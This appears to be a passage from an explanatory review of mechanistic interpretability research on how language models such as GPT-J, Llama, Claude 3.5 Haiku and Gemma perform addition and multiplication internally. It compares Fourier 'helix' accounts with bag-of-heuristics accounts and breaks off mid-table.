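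Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, MLPs account for most of the direct effect on the logits, and only a few late attention heads write the sum. Fine-tuning may explain why this differs from what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, since they trained it on sums for 50 epochs, whereas GPT-J learned addition from general text. Nikankin and colleagues also point to the fine-tuning, and regard the Fourier features as only one part of a more complex mechanism. But the GPT-J and GPT-2-XL studies also used different models, prompts and measurements.

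A module's logits also don't show where it got its information. GPT-J's late heads take the sum from earlier MLPs, so an attention module in GPT-2-XL that favours even numbers may only be passing on what an MLP has computed. Zhou and colleagues found waves with the same short periods in both the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-J without fine-tuning. But they ran the filters only on GPT-2-XL, so the split between attention and MLPs in the table may not hold for other models.

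### A toy readout

The Clock's readout formula shows why some errors are easier to make than others. The table applies it to 36 + 59, again with equal weights for the four circles, and also lists the scores from the long wave alone and the short waves alone. The weights are illustrative and were not fitted to any model.

| Candidate | All four waves | Only T = 100 | Only T = 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
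| 95 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 94 or 96 | 1.12 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.81 | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| 75 or 115 | 3.31 | 0.31 | 3.00 |
| 45 or 145 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

With all four waves, 85 and 105 score only 0.19 below 95, while 94 and 96 score 2.88 below it, so errors of ten are the easiest to make.

The other two columns reproduce the errors that Zhou and colleagues caused with their filters. With only the short waves, all numbers ending in 5 have the same score, so the answer can be off by any multiple of ten. With only the long wave, the numbers closest to 95 score almost as high as 95 itself, so the errors are small.

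The ranking of the wrong answers doesn't depend much on giving the waves equal weights. The wave of period 100 would need about 14 times the weight of each of the others for an error of two to be as likely as an error of ten.

### GPT-J's wrong answers

GPT-J gets 19.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. A little over half of its wrong answers are numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, of these, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high.

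Forgotten carries don't seem to explain why GPT-J's answers are sometimes 10 too low. A person who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95. If GPT-J made the same mistake, its answers should be 10 too low mainly when the last digits of the two numbers add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind in a chi-squared test.

The negative test is strong evidence against forgotten carries as the main cause, though it cannot rule out a small effect. The percentages imply more than 400 answers that were 10 too low. Only 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits require a carry, so if forgotten carries caused most of these errors, problems that require a carry would be clearly overrepresented among them. The result also fits the Clock algorithm, in which the circles add whole numbers without carrying.

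Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how the model turns the sum helix into logits. They took the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect and used the logit lens to see how each one changes the scores of the numbers from 0 to 198. The typical neuron raises and lowers these scores in a periodic pattern across the numbers, often with the same period as the strongest wave in its input. Simple sines and cosines don't fit the individual curves well. In the model's final logits, however, the most common dominant period is 10, so the numbers ten above and below the answer also get high scores.

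GPT-J's logits also slope downwards, so smaller numbers tend to score higher. In the toy readout, lowering the score by 0.01 for each step upwards leaves 85 only 0.09 behind 95, while 105 falls 0.29 behind. Kantamneni and Tegmark use this slope to explain why answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high, and why GPT-J makes more mistakes on sums of large numbers. The explanation is plausible, but they did not remove the slope to see whether the imbalance disappeared.

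Zhou and colleagues found similar errors with other prompts and larger numbers. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of ten, as were 73% of errors by Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The figure was 87% for Google's PaLM-2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers could not look inside these last three models, so they only suggest that Fourier features play a role there. When an error is a multiple of ten, the last digit is right. Any method that computes the last digit separately and more reliably than the rest would produce such errors, even without Fourier features.

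### Weak support for the right answer

Nikankin and colleagues looked in Llama3-8B's heuristic neurons for the cause of its arithmetic errors and considered two possibilities. A problem might match too few neurons, or it might match enough of them but they contribute too little to the right answer, because some don't fire when they should or barely raise its score.

They compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it did not. The unsolved problems matched more heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first possibility. To test the second, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the score its output vector gives the correct answer, and added the results. This total was slightly lower for the unsolved problems.

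They conclude that the model fails mainly because its neurons promote the right answer too weakly. The evidence is modest, since the sample is small and the difference is slight. The total support for the right answer also leaves out how strongly the neurons support other answers. If they support 95 strongly but 85 even more strongly, the model answers 85. A better measure would be the gap between the neurons' support for the right answer and their support for the number the model gave, which would also show whether the same neurons promote both.

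*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* also supports the idea that right and wrong answers come from the same process, describing the contrast between them as "a difference in degree rather than kind". It reports that in OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B, the same attention heads are active whether the answer is right or wrong, but the models tend to give their chosen answer a lower probability when it is wrong.

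It also traces some errors to how the model represents particular numbers. Sums in which the researchers' sinusoidal probe misread the embedding of at least one operand made up 41% of the addition errors of OLMo 2 13B but only 1% of those of Llama 3 3B. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern of the others, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is a small experiment, but it shows that an imprecise wave can cause errors. Štefánik and colleagues claim more broadly that a model's accuracy in arithmetic depends on how precisely its internal representations follow the wave pattern.

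### Would a bag of rules make the same errors?

Rules about digits and ranges can be scored in the same way as waves. As another illustration, suppose that eight neurons fire for 36 + 59, and that each adds one point to every number that fits its rule:

- Three rules concern the last digit: the answer is odd, is divisible by 5, and ends in 5.
- Two concern the tens: the tens digit is 9, and the answer is between 90 and 99.
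- Three are wider ranges: 80 to 109, 70 to 119, and 50 to 149.

| Candidate | Last digit | Tens | Wider ranges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 94 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 93 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 90 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 85 or 105 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

This bag gives the right answer, but it doesn't make errors of ten especially likely, since 85, 90 and 93 all score 6 points. If the rules about the last digit count double, 85 rises to 9 points, while 90 and 93 rise only to 7. If the rules about the tens count double instead, 90 and 93 rise to 8 and 85 stays at 6.

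A bag of heuristics can produce GPT-J's errors, but only if its neurons push harder for the last digit than for the tens, which the heuristics account doesn't require. The helix predicts these errors more directly, because three of its four circles repeat every ten numbers. The errors therefore favour the helix as a description of GPT-J, without ruling out a bag of heuristics.

Looking at which sums a model gets wrong might distinguish the two accounts. In the toy readout, 95 leads 85 by the same margin as 72 leads 62. With range rules, the margin depends on where the intervals begin and end. A neuron for 90 to 120 helps separate 95 from 85, but not from 105. If such neurons determine the tens, errors of ten should be rarer when an interval boundary falls between the right answer and the wrong one, whereas the boundaries should not matter if the circles determine them.

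### Longer sums and carries

Newer models rarely fail on sums this short. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports error rates of 2.58% for Llama 3 1B, 0.24% for Llama 3 8B and 0.00% for Microsoft's Phi 4 with numbers below 500. Recent studies of errors therefore use longer numbers, which a model has to write in several tokens. Carries do seem to matter for these longer numbers.

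In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3 writes one digit per token, starting from the left, so to get each digit right it must account for the carry from columns it has not yet written. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Wen and colleagues define the "carry potential" for the hundreds as 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives the correct carry, 1.

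They propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random noise and then rounds it down. If δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point and σ is the size of the noise, the chance of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. The formula then gives an error rate of about 50% at a whole number, 16% at a distance of 0.05 from one and 2% at a distance of 0.1. At 1.51, it is practically zero. The digits that were off by one followed this pattern fairly well, with an R² of 0.80.

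Wen and colleagues also tried to correct the digits with two probes, one for the column's own sum and one for the carry. The probes raised the model's per-digit accuracy only slightly from about 86%. Accuracy reached 96.0% when they replaced the carry probe with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they replaced the column-sum probe with the true column sum, so the carry is the less reliable of the two.

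A tens digit that is off by one makes the whole number off by ten, so Qwen3-4B and GPT-J can make the same error for different reasons. If noisy carries caused GPT-J's errors, its answers would be 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to ten or slightly more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such tendency in their test. The difference may come from the tokens, because GPT-J gives a two-digit answer all at once and doesn't need a separate carry. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) also found in *Close enough?* that the noisy-carry model does not describe multiplication errors in a small Qwen model.

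Larger commercial models show a similar weakness with carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those made by OpenAI's GPT-5. The first is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted by a few places. Misalignment caused most of the errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

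Most of Claude's errors are of the second kind, the "close carry", in which the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The carry potential in these columns is just below or just above 1, so the result matches the noisy-carry model.

Bie and colleagues also found that these failures are largely independent of each other. If each close carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 82% when p = 0.01 and n = 20. We would expect this pattern from random noise. But Bie and colleagues saw only the models' answers, so they could not tell whether the noise comes from imprecise waves, from rules that fire unreliably or from something else.

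## Separate routes for size and last digit, and their reuse in other tasks

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model from October 2024, does addition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looks for other tasks in which it uses the same parts. The researchers found that the model works out the answer's rough size and its last digit by separate routes and combines them near the end of its computation.

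### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using easier-to-interpret units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises feature activity, so on average only about 235 of the 30 million features are active at a token.

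The researchers then replace the neurons with the features and draw an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph has a node for each input token, active feature and likely output. Its arrows show how much each node adds directly to another, and a feature's preactivation is the sum of the values on its incoming arrows. Error nodes supply the difference between the features' output and the real MLP output. To make the graph readable, the researchers remove nodes with little influence on the answer and group similar features by hand.

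A graph describes this substitute network, so its paths are only hypotheses about Haiku. The researchers test them by changing the features' contributions inside Haiku itself and seeing how this affects the answer.

### Two routes to 95

For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues could check the label of each feature thoroughly. They recorded its activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The main features for 36 + 59 form these two routes:

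| Step | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read each number | about 30; about 59 | ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| Prepare to add | add something near 57 | add something that ends in 9 |
| Look up the pair | about 36 plus about 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | about 92 | ends in 5 |

The two routes combine in features for sums that end in 95, and these features raise the score of the token "95". The split between the routes resembles the one between approximation and classification that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

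The model can combine the routes without carrying a 1. If the size estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by almost five in either direction without changing the answer, but an estimate just below 90 would give 85. A model that adds this way should therefore tend to make errors of ten, as GPT-J does.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the third row lookup table features, because each one links a kind of pair to a property of its sum. They also explain why the model needs this step. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each operand and fires when the total passes a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. But the model can first detect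 particular pairs, and several of these detections can then activate the same feature. In Haiku, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and other pairs.

The Clock algorithm overcomes the same obstacle by multiplying. A gated neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums, could also avoid the lookup step. If one sum is positive only for totals above 4.5 and the other only for totals below 5.5, their product is positive only when the total is 5. The argument therefore applies fully to the transcoder's features, which have a single weighted sum, but not to every kind of neuron.

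### Disrupting one route at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features, a stronger change than setting them to zero. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the low-precision features for the two operands weakened the size route without affecting the last-digit route.

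There is good evidence that the two routes are independent, but the exact digits that result from an intervention are harder to predict. If suppressing "ends in 6" makes the model add 9 to itself, suppressing "ends in 9" should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. They also usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect, so their results are better evidence that an effect exists than of its normal size.

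The individual parts fit the heuristics account better than the helix account. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is a simple rule that covers one kind of problem, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. But the rules depend on each other in a definite order, which is missing from the idea of a "bag". Ameisen and colleagues describe their result as a step from a "Bag of Heuristics" to a "Graph of Heuristics".

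They consider their work complementary to Kantamneni and Tegmark's, because Haiku's features also separate rough size from remainders. But some important features, such as one that fires for numbers starting with 9 or 95, don't fit the helix because a few waves can't describe them.

The method may favour this conclusion. Because the transcoder has to represent each state with a few active features, it could split a smooth rotation into many features, each covering part of the circle. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some roughly periodic ones could be artefacts of an underlying periodic representation.

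### What the tracing can miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moves to the "=" sign but not why the attention heads move it there.

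The substitute network is also imperfect. With the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases on ordinary text. A substitute can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues found that their substitute predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well one layer later but much worse after many layers.

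Even the labels given to features can be wrong. The researchers first thought the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5, and they corrected the label after checking all 10,000 sums. They could do this because addition has a complete set of test cases, which most of the model's other tasks lack.

### How the model explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method people learn at school, but the graph for the answer "95" in this conversation contained the same two routes.

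The researchers conclude that the model has no insight into its own method. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, because adding correctly helped it predict the right number. The reply is therefore not evidence that the model carries digits. The reply is partly accurate, though, since the model seems to have memorised sums of single digits.

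### The same lookup feature outside sums

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one period began at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model had to predict that period's end minute, 45.

It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore influences the answer here as it does in a plain sum.

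The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly raise the score of "9", but they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features detect that the expression isn't finished and favour the second effect.

These examples show that a rule can be general without covering all of addition. One lookup feature handles the same pair of last digits in citations, tables and sums, and Naganna and colleagues found neurons that several prompt formats share. This reuse makes it unlikely that the model memorises each kind of text separately. It isn't evidence for either account of the addition itself, because a model could reuse rotating circles as well as lookup features.

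### One circuit for each digit

Haiku has one route for the last digit of the answer and others for its size. *Modular Arithmetic* proposes a finer division for the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, with separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

To find these groups, the researchers gave each model 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers in which no column required a carry. They then calculated each neuron's Fisher score, which is high when the neuron's activation is similar within each class of problems but differs between classes. For the units digit, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 belong to the same class because both have 7 + 1 in the units column. Neurons that score above a threshold form the circuit for that digit.

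The causal test works like this. In the sum 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replace the activations of the units circuit with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the units, the model should answer 573. The table shows how often such a swap changed the answer to exactly the intended number, for 200 pairs of problems per row:

| Model and task | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
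| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

A random change would rarely produce the intended number, so the circuits must be at least partly specific to one digit. But they are not cleanly separated. When the researchers swapped the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original sum fell by 79 percentage points, while that of the intended answer rose by only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer in which the tens digit had also changed, and about 30 went to answers that matched no combination of the two results' digits. These figures are best cases, because the researchers report the threshold that worked best for each circuit.

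In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belong to a digit circuit, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in the later layers to keep addition working. Many neurons in a digit circuit may therefore vary with the digit without doing much to compute it.

The division into digits depends partly on what the model has to write next. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit in only a few layers, and no units circuit.

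### What happens to a carry

In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers took the units circuit's activations from a sum that needs a carry, such as 347 + 415 = 762, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the circuit also passes on the carry, or 572 if it contains only the last digit. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. Swapping the tens circuit gave the same result, so *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

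This result also counts against the idea that Llama combines a last digit with a smooth estimate of size. The swap changes the last digit to 2 but should leave the estimate near 578, and the closest number to 578 that ends in 2 is 582. If Llama chose the closest number, its answers in these tests would have the higher tens digit about as often as the original one. Llama keeps the original tens digit more often, which suggests that it represents this digit as a separate property, as in the digit circles of Levy and Geva, and not only as a position on a smooth circle with period 100.

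The digit circuits are more organised than a bag of unrelated rules, but they could still consist of heuristics. *Modular Arithmetic* examined heuristic neurons and found that one for even results belonged to the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. The swaps show which digit a group of neurons controls, but not whether the neurons compute it by separate rules or by adding angles.

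### Adding months as if they were numbers

The clearest evidence for a general procedure comes from questions about calendars and clocks. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. It does this even though the months form a circle of 12 in its internal state, and it could have answered by moving six steps around that circle.

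They tested months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The model's accuracy already counts against movement around a circle, where passing from December to January should be as easy as any other step:

| Task | Correct if the answer is in the same cycle | Correct if it is past the end | Addition neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% | 16 |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% | 15 |
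| Hours | 100% | 60.6% | 26 |

The last column counts the neurons in layer 18's MLP that write to the directions that determine the answer. Feucht and colleagues searched for these neurons separately in each task, but all except one, found in the hours task, were among the 28 that the model uses for plain sums.

They located those directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that copying only the part of the residual stream along them has a predicted effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting point or the offset with 93% to 99% accuracy in all three calendar and clock tasks. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer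 instead. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that layer. Probes could not reliably find the circle of months, weekdays or hours at the last position until layers 22 to 25, so the model probably does not use it for this step.

### Moving sums between tasks

When Feucht and colleagues copied the layer 18 state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. At least 40% of such swaps gave the predicted answer in each of the three tasks, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

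The reverse experiment, which gave 14 from "six months after August", produced the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Two details of this result are hard to explain without a numerical sum. First, questions with the same answer gave different numbers. March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and the model's output after copying differed between the two. Second, the copied state never made the name of a month more likely.

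The model often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. When it failed questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", copying its internal state into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the error must arise later, when the model converts the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues located the model's number circles with probes trained only on plain sums. They then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers in the other tasks. For "four months after March", moving the internal sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. These interventions worked well on average but largely failed for some questions, including "three months after January".

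The evidence is weakest for weekdays. The researchers had to treat Monday as 5 in the copying experiments, and in the probe experiments they numbered the days starting with Saturday as 0 because that worked best. They admit they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also studied only one model and did not trace how it turns 14 into February.

### Is there a general procedure?

The numbers inside this shared adder fit the helix account better, because they lie on circles with base-10 periods even when the question has a natural period of 7, 12 or 24. The model also uses the adder in a way that looks like an algorithm. It converts August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back into a month. A model with only separate rules for months would not need to produce 14.

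This counts against a broad version of the claim that models have no general procedure for arithmetic, because Llama-3.1-8B has at least one adding stage that works the same way for several kinds of question. But the claim by Nikankin and colleagues is mainly about how the model computes a sum, and showing that tasks share a mechanism doesn't show how that mechanism works. The model could send every addition through an adder made up of many neurons that each follow a simple rule.

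The shared procedure may also be limited to addition. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July". *Modular Arithmetic* compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B and found an average overlap of only 19% for units, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. Nikankin and colleagues found considerably more overlap when they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, so it is uncertain how much of the adder is also used for subtraction.

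## Multiplication: where adding angles does not work

Adding two numbers' angles on a circle gives the angle of their sum, not of their product. A model that uses the Clock for 23 + 14 therefore needs another method for 23 × 14 = 322.

### One number turns the other

On the circle with period 10, 23 is at 108° and 14 is at 144°. Adding these angles gives 252°, the position of numbers that end in 7, such as 37. The product ends in 2, so it belongs at 72°. To get there, you have to turn through 14's angle three times, because 23 ends in 3:

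3 × 144° = 432° = 360° + 72°

In general, the angle of a × b is a times the angle of b, which is the same as rotating a times by the angle of b.

The Clock's identities can't do this. As b increases, the point for a + b moves around the circle at the same speed whatever a is. The point for a × b moves at a speed that depends on a's last digit:

| Last digit of a | Period of the product's wave as b increases |
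|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 |
| 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 or 7 | 3⅓ |
| 4 or 6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 0 | no wave, since the product always ends in 0 |

On this circle, computing the cosine for a + b requires two products, each multiplying one coordinate of a by one coordinate of b. Computing it for a × b requires at least six products, one for each row of the table, each multiplying a function of a by a function of b. The helix has circles for only three of these periods (10, 5 and 2), so neurons would have to construct the other waves, for example with the identity cos 3y = 4 cos³ y − 3 cos y.

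Looking up pairs of last digits is a simpler option. There are only 55 pairs if order doesn't matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has lookup features of this kind for sums. A similar feature for products could respond to "ends in 3 times ends in 4" and make answers that end in 2 more likely.

The rough size of a product is easier to compute, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 23 and 14 are about 1.36 and 1.15, which add up to 2.51, the logarithm of 322. A small error in this sum changes the product by a small percentage, so the size is still about right, but the last digit can be wrong.

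### Circles in a different order

Adding angles can work for products if the numbers are in a different order around the circle. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports this in a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, excluding zero. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. The network places each number on its circles according to that number's exponent.

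When the numbers are sorted by exponent, four frequencies stand out, and 96.9% of the MLP neurons respond mainly to a single frequency. This pattern is invisible in the usual counting order, where earlier studies had found a mixture of all frequencies. About 80% of training runs with different random starting points produced this mechanism.

The same trick nearly works for the last digit of a product. In 23 × 14, the two numbers leave remainders 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2 modulo 5, so we can place them in that order at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The angles for 23 and 14 are then 270° and 180°, which add up to 450°. This is the same as 90°, the position of remainder 2, so the product ends in 2 or 7. It must be even because 14 is, so it ends in 2.

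Multiples of 5 don't fit on this circle and need separate treatment. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied how small transformers handle such cases, mainly using products modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). The embeddings group numbers by the largest factor they share with 165. Within each of the larger groups, a few frequencies account for more than 94% of the variation when the numbers are put in the right order. For last digits, the corresponding groups would be {1, 3, 7, 9}, {2, 4, 6, 8}, {5} and {0}.

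These networks had only this task to learn, so they show what training can produce but not what a language model does. A language model could obtain the reordered circle from waves with periods 5 and 2.5. GPT-2-XL's embeddings contain both waves, but Kantamneni and Tegmark included only period 5 in their helix and did not test for a reordered circle.

### Products that fit in one token

Nikankin and colleagues tested four pretrained models on operands up to 300, using only problems whose answer is a single token. The models' accuracies were:

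| Model | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-J | 0.23 | 0.46 |

GPT-J seems to multiply better than it adds, probably because of how the problems were selected. Answers could be no larger than about 520, which excludes most products of two numbers up to 300. In about a third of the remaining problems, a factor is 0 or 1. For Llama3-8B, with a limit of about 1,000, the share is about a fifth.

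Even with this selection, multiplication uses more of Llama3-8B than addition. Its circuit needs 20 attention heads, compared with six for addition, and still has a faithfulness of only 0.90. All six addition heads are in layer 16 or earlier, but five of the multiplication heads are in layers 17 to 22, where the MLPs are already computing the answer. The model may be bringing in more information about the operands there, but Nikankin and colleagues describe the role of only the three heads that all four operations share.

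Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on one kind of multiplication, a × 1.5 for even numbers a below 100. In GPT-J, the helix recovered 66% of the real vector's effect (5.16 out of 7.86), compared with 86% for addition. It did worse than the PCA baseline (6.65) and barely better than the polynomial fit, whereas on addition it did much better than the polynomial.

The choice of multiplier may be part of the reason. Multiplying 4 by 1.5 gives 6, but multiplying 14 by 1.5 gives 21. The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so those circles can't determine the last digit of the answer. A circle with period 20 would separate them, but the helix doesn't have one. A whole-number multiplier such as 3 would have been a fairer test.

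The task also has only one variable operand, so it measures how much of the necessary information about a the helix contains, but can't show how GPT-J combines two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence for the Clock in addition is a helix for a + b at the last position, and they report no such result for a × b.

### Rules that suit multiplication

Many heuristic neurons can be more useful for multiplication than for addition. Any whole number times 14 is divisible by 7 because 14 is, so 23 × 14 must be too. A neuron that detects such a property in just one operand can therefore favour a set of answers that includes the correct one. For 23 + 14, knowing that 14 is divisible by 7 doesn't narrow down the answer unless the remainder of 23 divided by 7 is also known.

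Nikankin and colleagues show such a neuron in Llama3-8B. Neuron 9988 in layer 30 is labelled for divisibility by 13 in the first operand, the second operand and the result. The ten numbers its output vector most promotes are all multiples of 13, including 364, 455 and 910, which would almost never be true of ten arbitrary numbers. None of the helix's circles has a period of 13.

Other multiplication neurons resemble those for addition. Neuron 12521 in layer 21 fires for even results between 150 and 180. Neuron 8084 in layer 31 fires for results divisible by 5, and the ten numbers it promotes most all end in 0.

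A few rules of these kinds can single out 322. Suppose one neuron favours results from 300 to 330, another favours even results and a third favours multiples of 7. Only 308 and 322 fit all three. Adding a rule for results that end in 2 leaves only 322. The range and last-digit rules need information from both operands. The labels don't show whether the neurons get it from looking up digit pairs, from rotations on circles or from earlier neurons that have already computed the answer.

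The knockout experiments described earlier suggest that the model needs these neurons to multiply. Nikankin and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B on 50 problems per operator. Removing the neurons brought its overall accuracy close to zero, so it must have failed at multiplication as well as the other operations.

For one-token products in pretrained models, the evidence is therefore stronger for the bag of heuristics. Its supporters have found individual neurons that implement rules for products and shown that removing such neurons does specific damage. The helix captures part of how GPT-J represents the number it multiplies, but its supporters have not traced how a model turns two helices into a product. This conclusion applies more to the final layers, where most of the labelled neurons are, than to the step in which the operands first combine.

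### Intermediate values in Gemma

Many newer models write one digit per token, so they can finish computing the product while writing it. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) examined one of these models, Google's Gemma4-12B-it, as it multiplied two-digit numbers by one-digit numbers. They looked for the answer in the residual stream before the model wrote the first digit.

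The rough size of the product appears at earlier layers than its exact value. Probes based on long waves could estimate the size at layers where a classifier for the exact answer still did poorly. The correct answer was often among the classifier's top guesses there, but not ranked first. Exact classification improved sharply around layer 35 of 48.

Juan and colleagues also looked for values from long multiplication. For 23 × 4 = 92, these are

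- units product: 3 × 4 = 12
- tens total: 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, where the 1 is carried from the 12

They trained small sets of directions in the residual stream so that copying the activations along them from another problem would change one of these values. For the tens total, they used pairs such as 27 × 4 = 108 and 52 × 4 = 208, whose answers end in the same two digits. They could transfer the tens total almost perfectly in the later layers, but the model wrote the other problem's complete answer much less often.

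The tens total is weak evidence for long multiplication because it is the answer without its last digit (9 for 92, 10 for 108). A model using any method would contain it once it had the answer. The units product is more informative because 92 alone does not determine the 12. The influence of the units product peaked around layer 36, which is not clearly earlier than the layer where the full product becomes readable.

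Gemma's late layers also contain waves for the product, but these may not determine the answer. Juan and colleagues took the directions that control the model's arithmetic results and selected the 11 most closely aligned with Fourier waves. In Gemma, these 11 directions recovered only about 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

### What wrong products have in common

Bolton and colleagues studied errors instead of internal states. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to a three-digit times a four-digit number, and asked for only the answer. When the tens digit was wrong, they checked whether it and the correct digit were both odd or both even, which would happen 44.4% of the time if the wrong digit were random.

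| Model | Wrong tens digits that match in being odd or even | Correct products |
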